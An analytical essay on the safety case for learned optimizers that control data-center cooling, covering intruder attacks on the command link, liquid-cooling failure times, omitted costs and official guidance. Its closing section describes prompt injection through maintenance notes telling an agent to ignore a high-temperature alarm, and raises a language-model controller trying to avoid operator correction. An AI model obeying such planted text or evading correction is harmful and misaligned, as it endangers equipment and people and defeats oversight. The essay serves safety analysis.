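An owner who lets a learned controller run a chiller plant has to trust three things: the learned policy that picks the settings, the limits and checks around that policy, and the organization that maintains both. Good evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others. BCOOLER's savings of 9 and 13 percent show that its policy usually chose well, but not what would happen when it chose badly. Sound checks can also fail if nobody updates the limits after the site replaces a chiller.

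Google's published case for trusting its 2018 system rests mainly on the limits and checks placed on it. Of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list, only uncertainty estimation depends on the learned model's own estimates. The other seven could also be used with a much worse policy. Gamble and Gao's evidence about the policy itself concerns energy savings. They report that operators define the boundaries and can take back control at any time, but they do not explain who may widen the boundaries or how often staff practice a handover.

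### The argument in six premises

A case of this kind does not need the policy to be right every time. Gamble and Gao do not set it out formally, but their safeguards seem to assume the following:

1. The commands are few, and each has numerical limits.
2. People can list the dangerous states and measure them.
3. The plant changes slowly enough for people or software to correct a mistake.
4. A tested fallback is always ready.
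5. A meter records the objective, which is close to what the owner wants.
6. The optimizer does not model the people who oversee it.

If all six conditions hold, an owner can run an imperfect policy at acceptable risk. The limits keep a bad command from being extreme, the sensors show its effects, and the rules can take over before it does much damage. The controller also has no strategy for avoiding correction. The acceptable level of risk depends on the site, since water that is slightly too warm makes an office uncomfortable but can shut down a data center.

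### An intruder in the cloud link

The limits on BCOOLER's commands are designed for a sender that is trying to save energy. An intruder who took over the link between the cloud and the plant could send the most harmful command the limits allow. At one of the Trane facilities, the limits allowed zero to three chillers to run. Running none makes sense in cold weather, but on a hot afternoon it would leave the building without mechanical cooling.

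BCOOLER's own software would probably never send that command in hot weather, but an intruder could bypass the software, and then only the limits that the local control system enforces would matter. Luo and colleagues do not list those limits. If the two-hour minimum between chiller switches also applied to the rule-based controller, even a prompt failover might not restore cooling at once.

The assumption that bounded commands are safe therefore needs a stricter test than it usually gets. Engineers would have to find the worst permitted combination of settings for the hottest day and the heaviest load, then confirm that the plant could recover from it. Some limits would have to change with the weather, for example by requiring at least one chiller to run whenever the outdoor temperature exceeds a certain level.

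*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses this kind of risk. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving an AI system persistent access back in. This suits software that only reads data or gives advice, but a cloud controller that changes settings every five minutes needs a way to send commands into the plant.

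One alternative is to run the model on site, as Zhan and colleagues did in their two Chinese server rooms, but the computer there still needs secure updates. Neither Google post describes how the company protects its link.

### Hazards that nobody listed

BCOOLER's engineers struggled to write down every unacceptable state of an ordinary chiller plant, even though people have run such plants for decades. Liquid cooling inside servers is newer to most data centers. In the most common design, coolant flows through a cold plate, which is made of metal and mounted on each processor. In *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, an Uptime Institute report, Davis and Bizo (2023) describe failures that air cooling does not have. For example, water leaking inside a server can short-circuit the electronics with effectively no warning. They found no industry consensus on how to make these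 systems fault-tolerant, or on where the facilities team's responsibility ends and the computing team's begins.

The list of hazards is still growing. ASHRAE, an engineering society that publishes cooling standards, issued guidance on cold plates in 2024 and has since added a bulletin on how coolant loops go wrong. According to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong*, the bulletin recommends laboratory tests after filling a loop under vacuum, to confirm that the coolant is still evenly mixed. A controller that reads only temperatures and flows could not detect an uneven mix directly.

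A list of limits can also cover the right equipment but omit a dangerous behavior. Suppose it allows a coolant valve to be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent open. Moving the valve across that range in a fraction of a second breaks no limit, but the sudden change in flow can send a pressure surge through the pipes. A limit on the valve's speed would prevent this, but only if someone had foreseen the problem and added it to the list.

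Keeping the controller close to past operation gives some protection against hazards nobody has identified, because the plant has already survived those conditions. Google's narrower operating range probably helps in this way. A new building lacks this protection because it has no operating history.

### Racks that overheat in seconds

Google's controller acts every five minutes, which suits a hall of air-cooled servers. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, gives time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for such servers. A time constant is how long a temperature takes to complete about 63 percent of its eventual change. When the coolant stops, liquid-cooled servers at full load have only about 30 seconds before their processors slow down to avoid overheating.

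*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes a laboratory test that stopped both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the hottest type of server began to throttle after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, it began to throttle after 56 and 82 seconds, respectively. The table compares these results with estimates for other designs.

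| Cooling method | Time until servers slow down or overheat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Air | at least 1 minute, often several | ASHRAE's account of typical sites |
| Cold plates, liquid coolant, full load | 23 to 34 seconds | Alkharabsheh and colleagues' test |
| Cold plates, liquid coolant, near cooling capacity | a few seconds | Davis and Bizo's estimate |
| Cold plates, boiling coolant | 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo's estimate |
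| Servers submerged in a tank of liquid coolant | minutes | Davis and Bizo's estimate |

The processors in the 2017 test were rated at no more than 160 watts. Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs draw up to 2.3 kW each, according to Electronics360, or about 14 times as much. ASHRAE issued its call partly because nobody had published comparable measurements for such high-power chips.

A rough calculation suggests the time would still be short. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that a server with eight GPUs, including its metal and the water in it, absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree Celsius of warming. Eight GPUs at 2.3 kW each would warm that mass by about 1.5°C a second, or 30°C in 20 seconds. The chips themselves would warm faster, because heat takes time to spread through the rest of the server.

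If the pumps stopped just after a decision, a controller that runs every five minutes would not act again until the servers had been throttling for more than four minutes. An operator would probably be too late as well. Protection has to come from faster safeguards, such as spare pumps, backup power and the processors' own throttling.

A software fallback is also not enough during a power outage. Davis and Bizo write that most data centers provide battery backup for the computers but not for the cooling, which can stop for up to a minute while the generators start. Until then, even a tested rule-based controller can't run the pumps, because they have no power.

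A slow optimizer could still choose the coolant temperature while faster equipment handles faults, as long as its choices leave that equipment enough time to respond. In the test by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, using coolant at 45°C instead of 20°C cut the time available at full load by 11 seconds, or about a third. Warm coolant saves energy because outdoor air can often cool it without chillers. A controller rewarded only for saving energy would therefore tend to choose warmer coolant despite the lost time, unless engineers set a minimum for the time available.

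Good engineering can make the short response times manageable. ASHRAE recommends adding thermal inertia, keeping redundant cooling active and simulating rapid changes in advance, according to DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. An executive at NTT, an operator with more than 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity in the United States, says in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that it has had no major failures.

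A learned controller can also be faster. According to Phaidra's own figures, published in a 2026 event listing by the conference series AI Engineer, its liquid-cooling agent cut temperature overshoot during sudden load increases by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned PID control, with response delays below 10 seconds. That response would be fast enough for the racks in the 2017 test. But nobody can review a command in that time, so the limits have to be right before the agent starts.

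### Costs missing from the objective

BCOOLER's reward is easy to measure because it includes only the chiller plant's electricity use. The owner also pays for water and repairs, and a controller whose reward omits those costs can save electricity by increasing them.

BCOOLER's two-hour minimum between chiller switches still permits 12 switches a day. Such a limit prevents the worst wear but doesn't account for wear from the switches it allows. If each switch causes $20 of wear and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, switching is worthwhile only if it saves more than 200 kWh, but a controller that minimizes only energy use would switch to save 1 kWh.

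In BCOOLER, hand-written rules chose the number of chillers, so the learned model could not exploit this gap. But the model could adjust flows and temperatures every five minutes, and its reward did not discourage small changes that wear out valves and motors. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of wear, and their three-month trial was probably too short to reveal much.

The effect on water use is harder to predict. BCOOLER often chose colder condenser water, which reduces compressor power. The towers have to reject the building's heat plus the energy that the compressors add, so saving 50 kW of compressor power leaves them 50 kW less heat to reject and slightly reduces evaporation. But colder water also loses a larger share of its heat by evaporating rather than by warming the air, which increases evaporation. Without water readings from the trials, it is unclear which effect was larger.

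Owners can meter water use and add a price for water and a penalty for each chiller start to the objective. These figures will be imperfect. A water bill, for example, may understate scarcity in a dry region. But even a rough price would stop the controller from treating water as free.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA's non-binding guidance for owners of critical infrastructure recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the return. Google's system and BCOOLER both had such a fallback. CISA also warns that operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and suggests training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

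The guidance is harder to reconcile with how BCOOLER learned. CISA wants operators to test an AI system thoroughly on separate infrastructure before it reaches a working plant, but BCOOLER learned and explored on live buildings. Meta's method of training in a simulator is closer to the order CISA recommends.

CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". Under a strict reading, Google would have to go back to its 2016 advisory system. But the guidance also describes a looser arrangement for AI that updates control logic, in which safety thresholds or readings from other sensors trigger human intervention. Google's monitoring, failover and override fit this arrangement better. The guidance contains no measurements of how well either arrangement works, so it is useful as a checklist, but following it does not show that a system is safe.

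### Two readings of the record

On a favorable reading, the case shows how to deploy a learned optimizer responsibly. Google moved from advice to direct control in stages, and kept a narrow operating range, the old rules and an operator override. These precautions don't depend on the learned policy being good. In the Trane trials, similar precautions gave engineers time to correct faulty data and conflicting limits.

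A more skeptical reading is that a weak optimizer working within tight limits did no reported harm. BCOOLER, for example, looked only 15 minutes ahead. Su and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with safety constraints seldom runs on real energy systems, and that the examples come mainly from low-risk settings such as building energy management. Success there is weak evidence about settings where mistakes are more dangerous. Google has also published no incident data, so there may have been harm that went unreported.

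Even a perfect record must be long to rule out rare failures. If serious failures happen independently and at a constant rate, a record of *n* years without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. BCOOLER was scheduled to control each of its two sites for about 45 days, or a quarter of a year in total. With no serious failures, that would rule out only rates above about 12 a year. If Google had run its system at ten sites for eight years without a serious failure, that would rule out rates above about one every 27 years at each site. Google may have such a record, but outsiders can't check it.

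Each precaution makes sense whatever the outcome at Google, so the favorable reading is right about the engineering, but the skeptical reading better fits the published evidence on safety. Google could change that by releasing the number of hours under learned control, every failover and override with its cause, and the size and duration of each limit violation. The same figures for the rule-based controller would show whether the learned system had added any risk.

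Introducing faults deliberately would provide evidence sooner than waiting for them, since the most worrying ones rarely occur on their own. On a mild day with staff watching, an operator could add 2°F to a thermometer's reading or send a command outside the allowed range, then record which check caught the error and how long it took.

### Language-model agents at the controls

Researchers have begun to give building controls to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *ThermoLLM* (2026) uses one to control heating and cooling in several zones of a building. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) tests another on a building's air supply. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) critically reviews the subject, including readiness for deployment.

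An experiment in simulated farming used safeguards similar to BCOOLER's. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had language-model agents manage a wheat crop for 241 days, with no training for the task. One agent interpreted the day's readings, another proposed an action such as irrigation, and a third adjusted the amount. A fixed program then checked that the action was valid and within set limits. Afterward, a fourth agent reviewed the outcome and advised the others.

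The agents managed the crop about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller in the conditions where that controller had trained. They did much better than the controller after the researchers changed the location, soil and weather year, and they used a fraction of the fertilizer and water. But the comparison favors the agents, because the controller did not retrain for the new conditions, unlike BCOOLER, which retrained every day.

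Two of the premises can still hold if the optimizer is a language model. Commands stay bounded if the agent can only choose from a short list that fixed software checks, like the 17 actions in the farming simulator, but not if it has general access to the building management software. The rule-based controller can also remain as a fallback, since it works the same way whatever software it takes over from.

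The premise that people can list the dangerous states is harder to satisfy with a language model, which adds hazards of its own. It may invent a reading or misinterpret a real one. CISA also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. BCOOLER read 50 numbers and no text, but an agent that reads maintenance notes could come across a hidden instruction to ignore a high-temperature alarm.

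Whether the plant is slow enough for this procedure depends on the job. Kaushik and colleagues report 964 model calls and about 24 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for a run, or four calls and 99,000 tokens for each daily decision. At BCOOLER's pace, the same procedure would use about 28 million tokens a day. A large plant may be able to afford that, but four calls in succession might take too long for a rack that throttles in 23 seconds.

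The objective can still be measurable, as it was in the simulation, where the researchers tracked crop yield and resource use. But Kaushik and colleagues also imagine a user who asks an agent to "take care of my plants". That instruction may express the owner's wishes more fully than a count of kilowatt-hours, though no meter can show whether the agent has followed it.

CISA's guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It places language models mainly in business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. Phaidra makes a similar division, using a language model for Prism and reinforcement learning for its liquid-cooling agent. A language model that chose setpoints within fixed limits would leave most safety decisions to other software. If it could edit the limits or dismiss an alarm as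 a sensor fault, it would be making those decisions.

The premise about overseers is the hardest to keep if the optimizer is a language model. BCOOLER's inputs describe the plant, and operators affect its predictions only through the traces their overrides leave in the data. A language model has learned from text about people, including how they inspect and shut down machines, and it may receive instructions from its operators. An owner could no longer use a list of sensor inputs to rule out that the agent would try to avoid correction, although this does not show that it would. Operators would need an off switch, limits and a record of commands that the agent could not tamper with.
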